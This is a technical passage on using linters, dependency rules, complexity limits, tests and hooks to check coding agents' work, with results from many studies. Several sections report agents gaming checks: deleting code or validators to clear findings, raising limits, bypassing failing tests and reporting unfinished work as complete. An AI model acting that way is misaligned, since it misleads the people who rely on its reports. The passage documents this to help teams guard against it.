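The linter first parses the file into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree stands for a piece of code, and its children stand for the parts of that piece. The argument in the line above becomes:

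```
TSAsExpression            customer.id as unknown as OrderId
├─ TSAsExpression         customer.id as unknown
│  ├─ MemberExpression    customer.id
│  └─ TSUnknownKeyword    unknown
└─ TSTypeReference        OrderId
```

The linter then walks through the tree. Each rule lists the kinds of node it applies to, and the linter runs the rule's code whenever it reaches one. This rule, for the JavaScript and TypeScript linter ESLint, forbids casts to the shop's ID types outside `parsing.ts`:

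```js
const idTypes = ["UserId", "OrderId"];

export default {
  meta: {
    type: "problem",
    schema: [],
    messages: {
      cast: "Do not cast to {{type}}. Use a value that already has " +
            "this type, or call parse{{type}} on text from outside.",
    },
  },
  create(context) {
    return {
      TSAsExpression(node) {
        const type = context.sourceCode.getText(node.typeAnnotation);
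        if (idTypes.includes(type) && !context.filename.endsWith("parsing.ts")) {
          context.report({ node, messageId: "cast", data: { type } });
        }
      },
    };
  },
};
```

ESLint adds the position and prints:

```
src/support.ts
  42:19  error  Do not cast to OrderId. Use a value that already has
                this type, or call parseOrderId on text from outside.
```

A plain text search for `as OrderId` would also find this line, but it would match comments and renamed imports as well. The rule ignores both because it checks only casts. But it misses `customer.id as any`, which suppresses the compiler error just as well, and the older cast syntax, which puts the type in angle brackets before the value. It also raises a false alarm when a test casts a made-up ID to create a sample order.

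### Rules about imports

A dependency rule applies the same idea to whole files. The tool dependency-cruiser builds a graph of every import in a JavaScript or TypeScript project, with files as nodes and imports as arrows. It then checks each arrow against a list of forbidden ones.

Suppose the web shop has three layers: request handlers at the top, services in the middle and the order store at the bottom. Each layer may import from the layers below it. If the store imported something from a handler, a change to a web page could break the store, and nobody could test the store without the web code. This rule forbids such imports:

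```js
{
  name: "store-no-upward-imports",
  severity: "error",
  comment: "Layers: handlers -> services -> store. The store must not " +
           "import from above. Pass the value in as an argument.",
  from: { path: "^src/store/" },
  to:   { path: "^src/(services|handlers)/" },
}
```

Real projects need exceptions to their rules, and custom lint rules can include them. Red Hat wrote four custom lint rules, a few hundred lines in all, for a codebase that contains an old and a new version of the same interface. One rule requires certain folders in the new version to use the new permission system and lets the other folders in that version keep the old one. Because the rule contains the exception, neither people nor agents have to remember it.

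### Security scanners and complexity limits

A security scanner is a linter whose rules describe dangerous code. Bandit, a scanner for Python, has lists of risky functions and libraries, and it rates each finding for severity and confidence. For example, it flags SQL queries built from strings, because an attacker's input could become part of the query. More elaborate scanners also trace untrusted data through the program to places where it could do harm.

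With a complexity limit, the linter reports every function whose complexity is above a number the team chooses. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it. A function with two `if` statements and a loop has a complexity of 4.

### Why the wording of a message matters

An agent reads its instruction file before it writes any code, and may have forgotten the relevant line by the time it applies. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests in 81 open-source repositories and found that agents ignored explicit instructions about logging 67% of the time. The paper suggests linters as a remedy but does not test them. A lint message arrives just after the mistake, gives the line number, and reappears on every run until the agent changes the code or suppresses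 the message.

Feedback is much more useful when it shows where the problem is. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. In one study, researchers asked the older model CodeLlama-70B to speed up programs. The programs ran 9.6% faster when the model received timings for each line, and 51.9% slower when it received only totals. Rewording feedback matters less; in another study, having a language model put Bandit's reports into words added only 1% to 2%. This suggests that teams should use a linter's messages to provide facts the model can't guess, such as the name of the function to call instead.

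### Böckeler's dashboard experiment

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes using coding agents to rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch. The TypeScript application combines data from several web services and shows community managers the activity in their chat spaces. She used Cursor, Claude Code and OpenCode, mostly with Claude Sonnet. She gave the agents almost no written guidance on code quality, to see how well they would do with feedback from tools. ESLint, dependency-cruiser, a type checker, a security scanner and the tests ran while the agents worked. She did not build a second version without the tools for comparison, so the results are one experienced developer's observations.

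The lint rules that caught the most typical agent faults were limits on the number of function arguments, function and file length, and cyclomatic complexity. ESLint's default preset enables none of these rules.

Böckeler also replaced some of ESLint's messages with her own. ESLint can warn about the type `any`, for instance, but `any` is sometimes reasonable, so she asks the agent to use its judgement and, if it keeps `any`, to suppress the warning with a comment that gives the reason. For numerical limits, she lets the agent raise the limit slightly when refactoring seems unnecessary or impossible. If the function keeps growing, ESLint will warn about it again, which it wouldn't do if the warning had been suppressed.

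The complexity limit was the only rule with which the agent often used this freedom. When Böckeler pressed the agent, it came up with good refactorings instead. She later found that she had never written a message for that rule, so the agent had no instruction to treat raising the limit as a rare exception. This is a single case, but the behavior is easy to understand, because raising the limit takes one small edit instead of the many needed to refactor a function.

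She added dependency rules about halfway through, when the folders had already become somewhat haphazard. An agent helped her define the layers and wrote the configuration. She says the syntax would otherwise have slowed her down. One rule stopped the code that calls outside services from importing the code that coordinates it, and its error message restated the whole layer structure. The rules helped the agent tidy the existing code. It broke them a handful of times afterwards and used the error messages to correct itself. She also needed a rule that every new file must go in one of the planned folders, because the layering rules don't cover folders that the agent invents. She thinks rules like these can replace a written description of the folder structure.

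### Findings before and after feedback

Controlled studies usually run an analyser on generated code, return the findings to the model and repeat until the analyser finds no problems or the budget runs out. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) calls this external feedback, as opposed to a model criticising its own work.

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, gave GPT-4o 470 Python tasks and up to ten rounds of feedback from Bandit and Pylint, a general linter for Python. Each finding appeared next to the line it concerned. These are the results with three findings per round:

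| Share of programs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A security finding | 42.7% | 13.8% |
| A style finding | 87.0% | 13.6% |
| A warning about reliability | 56.2% | 14.0% |
| A suggestion to refactor | 14.7% | 2.6% |
| An error | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| All tests passed | 35.7% | 46.6% |

The rise in the last row may not be due to the linters, because the model also received details of failed tests. About 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the version they were meant to improve.

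The same tools supplied both the feedback and the score, which can hide bad repairs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o inserted a table's name into an SQL query, and Bandit flagged it. The model replaced the name with a placeholder, and the finding went away. But SQLite doesn't accept placeholders for table names, so the new query fails every time.

Kadam ran a similar loop with Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models, and reports that it reduced maintainability findings per thousand lines by 61% to 64%. Cognitive complexity, which the feedback did not cover, barely changed. For all four models, an AI judge rated the resulting code lower than the best of four ordinary attempts. On a benchmark of repository tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 66% with the loop and 75% in a single attempt without it, while the other three models showed no clear change.

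At least some of Kadam's figures need checking, however. Kadam reports that the share of Opus 5.5's programs with a security finding falls from 42.67% to 13.79%. Blyth and colleagues published the same two percentages for GPT-4o, although they measured the findings with different tools.

### Rules that only the project has

General-purpose rules tend to cover problems that a good model can already detect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested project-specific rules, such as which layer may import from which. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and had Claude Code repair them, five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding included a location and a goal for the repair, but no finished patch. A repair counted only if the code still compiled and kept its new feature.

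| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Without findings, the models repaired defects that were visible in the code, such as leftover calls to a renamed function's old name, in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Fable repaired violations of architecture rules in 13 of 45 runs without findings and in all 45 with them. Sonnet with findings made successful repairs in twice as many runs as Fable without them, at $0.17 per change instead of $0.91.

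Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, and the checker had rules for every type of defect she planted, which a real project's checker would not. The agents that were given findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment that would switch the feedback and the goal on and off separately. Still, the gain is large, and it fits with the results of nine free tools on the same pull requests, which together found 8 of the 31 defects at their default settings. Most of the defects they missed broke rules that nobody had given them.

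Agents can do much of the work of writing those rules, but their output needs checking. *Still Manual?* (2026) used a language model to turn written Java standards into settings for the linter Checkstyle, and the model chose the right setting 73.5% of the time. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents wrote rules for more powerful analysers. Among the alerts the researchers examined, 2 of 78 were false alarms when the agents could run their rules as they worked, compared with 16 of 64 when they could not.

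### Satisfying the rule without fixing the code

Deleting the code a finding refers to may be the quickest way to clear the finding. In Wynter's study, Fable working alone deleted or emptied a file of the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. When the checker reported only its findings, Haiku, Sonnet and Fable still removed features in 19, 29 and 17 runs. When it also reported missing files, these numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. Even then, in two Python pull requests where the planted defect was a forbidden import between layers, some agents cleared it by deleting a validator and keeping the rest of the file.

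Complexity limits invite a subtler version of this. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, sent agents a short report each time they changed code, listing every changed function with a complexity above 6. They measured how much of a program's complexity lies in functions with a complexity above 10, and call this share erosion. With *c* for a function's complexity and *n* for its number of lines:

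erosion = (sum of *c*√*n* over functions with *c* > 10) ÷ (sum of *c*√*n* over all functions)

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, which contributes 20 × 10 = 200, and ten functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines, which contribute 4 × 5 = 20 each. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5. If an agent splits the large function into four with complexities of 5 or 6, erosion drops to zero, even though the program still has the same number of decision points.

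The control group received general advice on readable code at the same points, but no measurements, to separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of being reminded. The table shows erosion in the control group and how it changed when agents also got the complexity report, on two benchmarks in which agents build Python programs.

| Model | Commit0: advice only | Change | SlopCodeBench: advice only | Change |
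|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

The reports nearly eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench. Haiku had little erosion left to remove there because the advice alone had already lowered it by 0.383. On a third benchmark, where agents updated existing projects, the effect was tiny because most of the code already existed.

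Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged every function with a single caller back into that caller, between 3% and 46% of the difference remained on Commit0 and between 8% and 18% on SlopCodeBench, for the three models other than Haiku. But they also checked 20 of the largest reductions by hand, and in 17 the agent had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. On SlopCodeBench, total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for those three models. They detected no effect on correctness.

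### Suppressions and false alarms

Every linter lets programmers suppress its warnings, usually with a comment that turns a rule off for one line. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false alarms account for only a small part of these suppressions, and that many suppressions add technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. The study predates coding agents, but agents can add suppressions much faster than people.

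Suppressions do leave a record, and Böckeler found the agent's suppressed warnings and raised limits a good place to begin her code review. *Using Linters to Direct Agents* (Sng, 2025), written for Factory, a company that sells coding agents, recommends giving exceptions an expiry date and linking them to a written decision. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) first classifies a warning as true or false, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. This avoids rewriting good code to satisfy a bad rule, but wrongly classifying a warning as false hides a real defect.

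An agent that acts on every finding will refactor code that was fine. Each new set of rules Böckeler switched on flagged more supposed problems, some important and some irrelevant, and she worries that too much feedback could push an agent into over-engineered refactorings. When she gave a model statistics on the imports and calls between files, it listed a component she had deliberately made central as one of the biggest problems.

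A precise checker can also prevent needless edits. Wynter included five pull requests with no defects. When she asked agents working alone to review the changes and fix any problems, they edited or removed correct code in 64% to 100% of runs. Agents asked to fix the checker's findings made no edits, because there were no findings.

### Rules that pull against each other

Böckeler's limits on file and function length led the agent to split large pieces of the interface into smaller ones, which was often useful. But the interface used React, a library in which a component receives its data as properties from the component that contains it. When the agent split one long component into a chain of short ones, it had to pass the same values through every component in the chain, and the lists of properties grew. The connections between components became harder to follow, even though each component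 met the length rules.

Chapados and colleagues measured a similar conflict. A report that listed changed lines no test had run, but left out complexity, raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.057 on average. With both reports, erosion fell nearly as much as with the complexity report alone, so a team can sometimes correct the side effect of one rule by adding another.

### What a clean report leaves open

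A linter checks syntax and names, and a dependency rule checks imports and folders. Neither can detect that the web shop's discount formula charges 10% of the price instead of taking 10% off. They also could not detect that Böckeler's agent had written almost the same code for three routes. An AI review of the design found this duplication later.

According to Sng, Factory considers a change done when the linter reports no problems. This works as a condition for merging if other checks cover what the linter can't detect. Böckeler is more cautious and warns of "a false sense of security", recalling that teams once had good reason to distrust lint results as a measure of quality.

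Agents can also wrongly take a clean report to mean that the code is correct. One of Wynter's pull requests made a function parameter required but left four calls without it. The checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and the next report was clean. Without the checker, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. Sonnet and Fable gave the parameter a default value, which fixed every call at once. Wynter suggests that checkers report every affected place, even uncertain ones, and that agents be instructed to look for related problems beyond those reported.

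## Tests as a check on behaviour

Unlike a type checker or a linter, a test runs part of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the one its author expected. This one catches the web shop's faulty discount formula:

```ts
test("a 10% discount takes a tenth off the price", () => {
  expect(Discount.of(10).applyTo(200)).toBe(180);
});
```

The faulty formula, `price * (this.percent / 100)`, returns 20. The test fails and prints the expected and actual values, which is usually enough for an agent to find the mistake.

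If the test passes, the program turned a price of 200 into 180 at a 10% discount on this run. The test doesn't show whether other discounts and prices work. Whoever wrote the test also chose 180 as the right answer, so a pass shows only that the result matches what that person or agent expected. A poorly chosen input can also hide a fault. At a 50% discount, the right formula and the faulty one both turn 200 into 100, so a test with that input would pass either way.

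### Kinds of test

The test above is an example test, with one input and one expected result. Example tests catch mistakes that somebody thought to check for, such as a wrong formula or a forgotten case. They also catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Böckeler points out in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* that when an old test fails, the agent has to work out whether it broke something by accident or whether the behaviour was meant to change and the test is out of date. The agent may decide wrongly, but without the test it would have had no reason to consider the question.

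A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for all inputs, using a tool that generates inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule could be that a larger discount never leads to a higher price. The tool would quickly catch the faulty formula, which charges 20 at a 10% discount and 40 at 20%. Such tests are good at finding combinations of inputs that an agent didn't test, but the rule must be strict enough to rule out the fault. The faulty formula would always pass a test that only required the discounted price to lie between zero and the full price. Fuzz testing is a related method that feeds the program malformed or unexpected data to catch code that can't handle it.

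Approved fixtures suit output that is too long to type into a test, such as an invoice. The tool runs the program on a stored input and saves the result, which a person reads and approves. Later runs fail if the output differs from the approved copy. For example, if an agent changed how the shop rounds prices, the tests might fail on forty invoices. Böckeler reports in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that some of her colleagues get good results with this pattern but use it only where it fits. The person must also read the changed invoices before approving them, because any mistake the agent made would otherwise become part of the expected output.

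An end-to-end test starts the whole application and uses it as a customer would, for instance by clicking the cancel button in a browser and checking the list of orders. It catches mistakes in how parts connect, such as a button that calls the wrong function, even when each part works alone. These tests are slow, and a failure often shows that something broke without showing where, which gives the agent less information for fixing it.

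Tests of a single part avoid this by replacing the other parts with mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. If an agent mocks the order store so that cancelling always succeeds, its test of the cancel button will pass even if the real store could not find the order. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents change tests and add mocks more often than other contributors, and suggests that mocks make tests easier to generate but less effective at checking real interactions. Such comparisons can mislead if they pool all projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Java pull requests, shows that agents are more common in some projects than in others, and that pooling can hide or even reverse the difference between agents' tests and people's.

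### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. Suppose the shop calculates its delivery charge like this:

```ts
function delivery(total: number, express: boolean): number {
  let charge = 5;
  if (total >= 50) charge = 0;
  if (express) charge += 10;
  return charge;
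}
```

An agent writes one test, which checks that `delivery(60, true)` returns 10. The call runs all six statements (each `if` line contains two), so statement coverage is 6 ÷ 6 = 100%. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions. The function has two decisions with two outcomes each, and the test produces only the "yes" outcome of both, so branch coverage is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

A mutation testing tool puts each fault into its own copy of the function, called a mutant, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails has killed the mutant, and a mutant survives if every test still passes. Here are five mutants and three possible tests:

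| Planted fault | `delivery(60, true)` is 10 | `delivery(20, false)` is 5 | `delivery(50, false)` is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge = 5` becomes `charge = 6` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `+=` becomes `-=` | Killed | Survives | Survives |
| `if (express)` becomes `if (true)` | Survives | Killed | Killed |

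The agent's single test kills two of the five mutants, a mutation score of 40%. Adding the test in the middle column raises branch coverage to 100% and the mutation score to 80%. The remaining mutant charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50, and only the last test kills it. If the agent had called `delivery(60, true)` without checking the result, statement coverage would still be 100%, but the mutation score would be zero.

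Mutation testing can be slow. With 1,000 mutants and a test suite that takes 30 seconds, running the whole suite on every mutant takes more than eight hours. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so a perfect score may be impossible.

Böckeler's dashboard contains a real example. Her agent had written all the tests, and she had supervised them mainly by watching coverage and trying out the application by hand. A file called `mappers.ts` had 100% statement coverage and 75% branch coverage but no unit tests, which test a file's own functions directly. A large acceptance test of the whole application happened to call those functions while checking something else. When Böckeler ran the mutation testing tool Stryker, 13 mutants in the file survived. A later change to a small helper function in the file could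 have broken a graph in the interface without causing any test to fail.

She found the agent very helpful in going through the surviving mutants and planning where to improve the tests. Stryker's report was so large that it could have taken up too much of the context window, so she had an agent write a script that looks up only the relevant parts.

### How much agents' tests detect

Researchers can also use mutation scores to compare agents. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked them to write a complete set of tests for each, without showing them the program. The benchmark ran each set of tests on the real application and on an average of 74 mutants, each breaking a single requirement. In a separate task, the same agents wrote each application from the same specification.

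| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Its tests that passed on the real application | Reference tests its own application passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

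The agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of what they described. Most of their tests were valid, but even the best set missed almost half of the planted faults. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the planted fault made it ignore all but the first. Opus caught the fault by testing with two paths, while Sol tested only one and missed it. Sol's test suites were about a fifth of the size of the reference suites. Giving the agents the working application as well made no difference to their scores, so the difficulty seems to be in thinking of what to test. More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest, at about five times the cost.

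These mutants are harder to kill than the ones a tool like Stryker produces. Egashira and colleagues refined them so that 73% fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has several hundred, so a score of 55% here doesn't mean a team's own tests would miss 45% of ordinary bugs. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are no longer the newest models in their series. The gap between the columns is likely to last longer than the exact scores, because a large set of passing tests looks reassuring whether or not it can detect anything.

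Strong tests can also fail by rejecting good code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 reported bugs and ran them on 82,579 attempted fixes, which they had already sorted into correct and incorrect using the projects' official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect fixes but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For Claude Fable 5.1's tests, the figures were 83.7% and 62.2%. An agent that relied on such tests would often rewrite a fix that was already correct.

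Sol had the best result, but only 9.2% of its test suites reproduced the bug and judged every fix correctly. This is a strict standard, since a task has about 130 fixes on average and a single wrong verdict is enough to fail. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that agents found easy. Still, one of their cases shows how reasonable a bad test can look. Caddy, a web server, failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. Sol's test failed on the broken version and passed on the official fix. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error message when the list was empty. The bug report mentioned neither point. The test accepted a third of the incorrect fixes and only half of the correct ones.

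Generated tests can be useful even when most of them are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) describes an agent system that resolved more issues with generated tests, although on average only 23% to 46% of them were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed after the official fix. An agent can investigate a failing test and decide that the test itself is wrong. A gate blocks the change whether or not the test is right, so a team should be more careful about which generated tests it uses as gates.

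### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

If the agent takes "a 10% discount" to mean that the customer pays 10%, it writes the faulty formula and then a test that expects 20. The test passes and coverage is complete. Even the mutation score may be perfect, because mutation testing measures only whether the tests detect changes to the current code, whether or not that code is correct. The same thing happens when an agent runs its finished code and copies the output into the test as the expected value. Böckeler considers tests that confirm faulty behaviour a much harder problem than weak tests, and her experiment deals only with weak tests.

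A team can give the tests to a separate author, who sees the requirement but not the code. A misunderstanding then gets through only if both authors share it. The second author can be another agent, but two sessions of the same model may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A person who writes or checks even a few of the expected results adds more independence. However, a separate author may test for things nobody asked for, like the error message in the Caddy case.

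If the agent writes the tests first, it can't copy the output of code that doesn't exist yet. This order also allows a simple mechanical check, since a test of new behaviour should fail on the old code. The company Cognition uses this check in its benchmark FrontierCode, which runs the agent's tests on the original program and requires them to fail (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). This removes tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but not much else. The Caddy test would have met this condition, and so would a test that fails for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelt function name that the agent later corrects. Writing the test first also doesn't help if the agent misreads a requirement, because it will put the same mistake into both the test and the code.

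Held-out tests are tests that the agent never sees. The shop might keep a set on its build server and tell the agent only whether its change passed. The agent then can't write code that handles only the tested cases. But it also gets less help, because it needs the details of a failure to fix the mistake. If the server starts sending full error messages after each attempt, the agent can fit its code to them, and the tests gradually become ordinary visible ones. It makes sense to have both, with visible tests to guide the work and a smaller hidden set to judge the result.

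### Studies of test-first work

Programmers have practised test-driven development for decades. They write a failing test, write just enough code to pass it, tidy up the code and repeat. Simply telling agents to work this way gives poor results.

*TDAD* (2026) measured regressions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a single small model. Without special instructions, the regression rate was 6.08%. When the instructions told the agent to write tests before code, it rose to 9.94%. The agent did better when a tool analysed which existing tests a change could affect and gave it that list. The paper concludes that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need to know the procedure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar lesson from a study of AGENTS.md files, in which instructions led agents to run more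 tests without resolving more issues.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,000 runs in which six models from late 2025 worked on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and could choose whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because other differences between the models could explain this gap, they also reran four of the models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new tests. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant, although the amount of computing used changed greatly for three of the models.

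The content of the test files helps explain this. They contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. The agents were using tests to see what the program did, as a programmer does with print commands while debugging, and there are other ways to find that out. The study's results are limited because the agents didn't always follow the new prompts. With the least responsive model, only 37% of runs changed as requested. SWE-bench also scores a single fix, so it can't measure whether a test would have prevented a regression six months later, which is a large part of why teams keep tests.

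The most favourable result comes from web applications. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) presents TDDev, a system that derives acceptance tests from the written requirements, runs them on the running application and translates each failure into a form the coding agent can use. With capable models or reliable feedback, this improved accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. Other combinations gained little or got worse. TDDev showed the agent how its application behaved in use, which an instruction alone to write tests first does not do. This difference probably explains the mixed results better than the order of the steps does.

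### Wrong patches that pass

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench let researchers count the wrong patches that tests miss on a large scale, because hundreds of agents have attempted the same tasks. Each task uses the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the thirty best agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for code that the patch affected but no test ran. Then a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and wrote more tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

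In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. 25 patches left this out, so a numeric password would have caused a crash. They passed the original test because it used the password "secret", which was already text.

The task as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords, so those 25 patches may have been wrong or the request may have been incomplete. The same doubt applies to part of the 19.8%, because the language model that wrote the new tests could see the official fix. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by loosening any test that depended on details of that fix. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that the benchmark also inflated scores by running only the test files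 that the developers had changed along with their fix, so a patch could break something elsewhere and still count as a success.

Newer benchmarks have had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends using it. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to experienced engineers. Other tests were too strict and rejected working code over details that the task never mentioned. Both faults arise because developers write the tests in a pull request, like most tests in most companies, to confirm one particular change. They have no reason to consider other changes that somebody might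 have made instead.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it is correct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether patches pass tests with whether they are fit to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged none of them ready to merge. All four that had passed the hidden tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, and three had formatting, linting or typing problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

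That was a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These were mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore used 68% as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

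After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't resolve the issue, which better tests might have caught.

The "half" shouldn't be read as a current rate. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which is now several generations old. The agents also had only one attempt each and couldn't respond to the review, as a human contributor would. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The distinction between passing and being acceptable doesn't depend on the model, though, and FrontierCode has a good example. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should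 use to print all its warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so no test of the program's behaviour can detect the difference. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of such a warning will go there, and the rest will still go to the error stream.

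FrontierCode's graders combine tests with maintainer-written criteria, some of which a language model assesses. When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of tasks. That score is now out of date, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

### Satisfying a test without doing the task

In most of the wrong patches described so far, the agent tried to solve the problem and the tests missed its mistake. Agents also sometimes get a test to pass without doing the task it is meant to check. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 16,586 problem reports from the public pages of widely used coding tools and models, and confirms 547 cases in which an agent did harm during ordinary work. The paper rates 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity. The cases include agents that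 bypassed failing tests and agents that reported unfinished work as complete.

The 547 cases cover many other kinds of harm and come from users who were annoyed enough to file a report, so they don't show how often an agent will do this on a given task. Benchmark operators see it often enough to plan for it. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the maintainers' existing solution, and FrontierCode scores runs that consulted one as zero. A passing result is weaker evidence when the agent could also change the checks that produce it, so the section on where checks run covers protecting test files and test counts.

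### Requirements that nobody stated

Suppose the shop's developers ask for a cancel button and say nothing about orders that have already left the warehouse. The agent decides to refund the customer in that case, and either it or a second agent reading the same request writes a test that expects the refund. The code passes and the mutation score is high, but the shop now refunds customers who still receive their goods. More tests wouldn't have helped, because each would have needed an expected result and nobody had decided what it should be. In Böckeler's words, correctness is "outside any sensor's remit" if people didn't clearly specify what they wanted. Writing a test can reveal the gap if its author asks the developers what should happen to a shipped order before filling in the expected result.

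## Where checks run and what makes them binding

A failed check matters only if it has consequences, and that depends largely on where the check runs. Suppose the agent in the web shop has written the cancel button. Tools can check this change at five points before it joins the main code.

| Point | Typical delay | What a failure does | Who can skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an edit | Up to a few seconds | Sends the agent an error message, but the edit stays | Anyone who can change the agent's settings |
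| Before the agent finishes | Seconds to minutes | Sends the agent back to work | Anyone who can change the agent's settings |
| Before a commit | Seconds to minutes | Stops the commit | Anyone who commits |
| In CI | Minutes to hours | Marks the change as failed | Anyone who can edit the CI configuration |
| At merge | None, or another CI run if the main code has changed | Blocks the merge if the check is required | People with permission to bypass or change the merge rules |

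"Anyone" includes the agent if it works with a developer's permissions.

### While the agent works

Claude Code can run a hook after each edit, for instance to lint the changed file. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, this hook can't block the edit, which has already happened, but it can pass an error message to the model. A hook tied to the editing tools won't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Another kind of hook runs after any change to a listed file, but shows its errors only to the user.

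A hook at the end of the turn can do more. If it blocks, the agent has to continue and receives the hook's message as the reason. The web shop could use this one:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! npm test > /dev/null 2>&1; then
  echo "Tests fail. Run npm test and fix them before finishing." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

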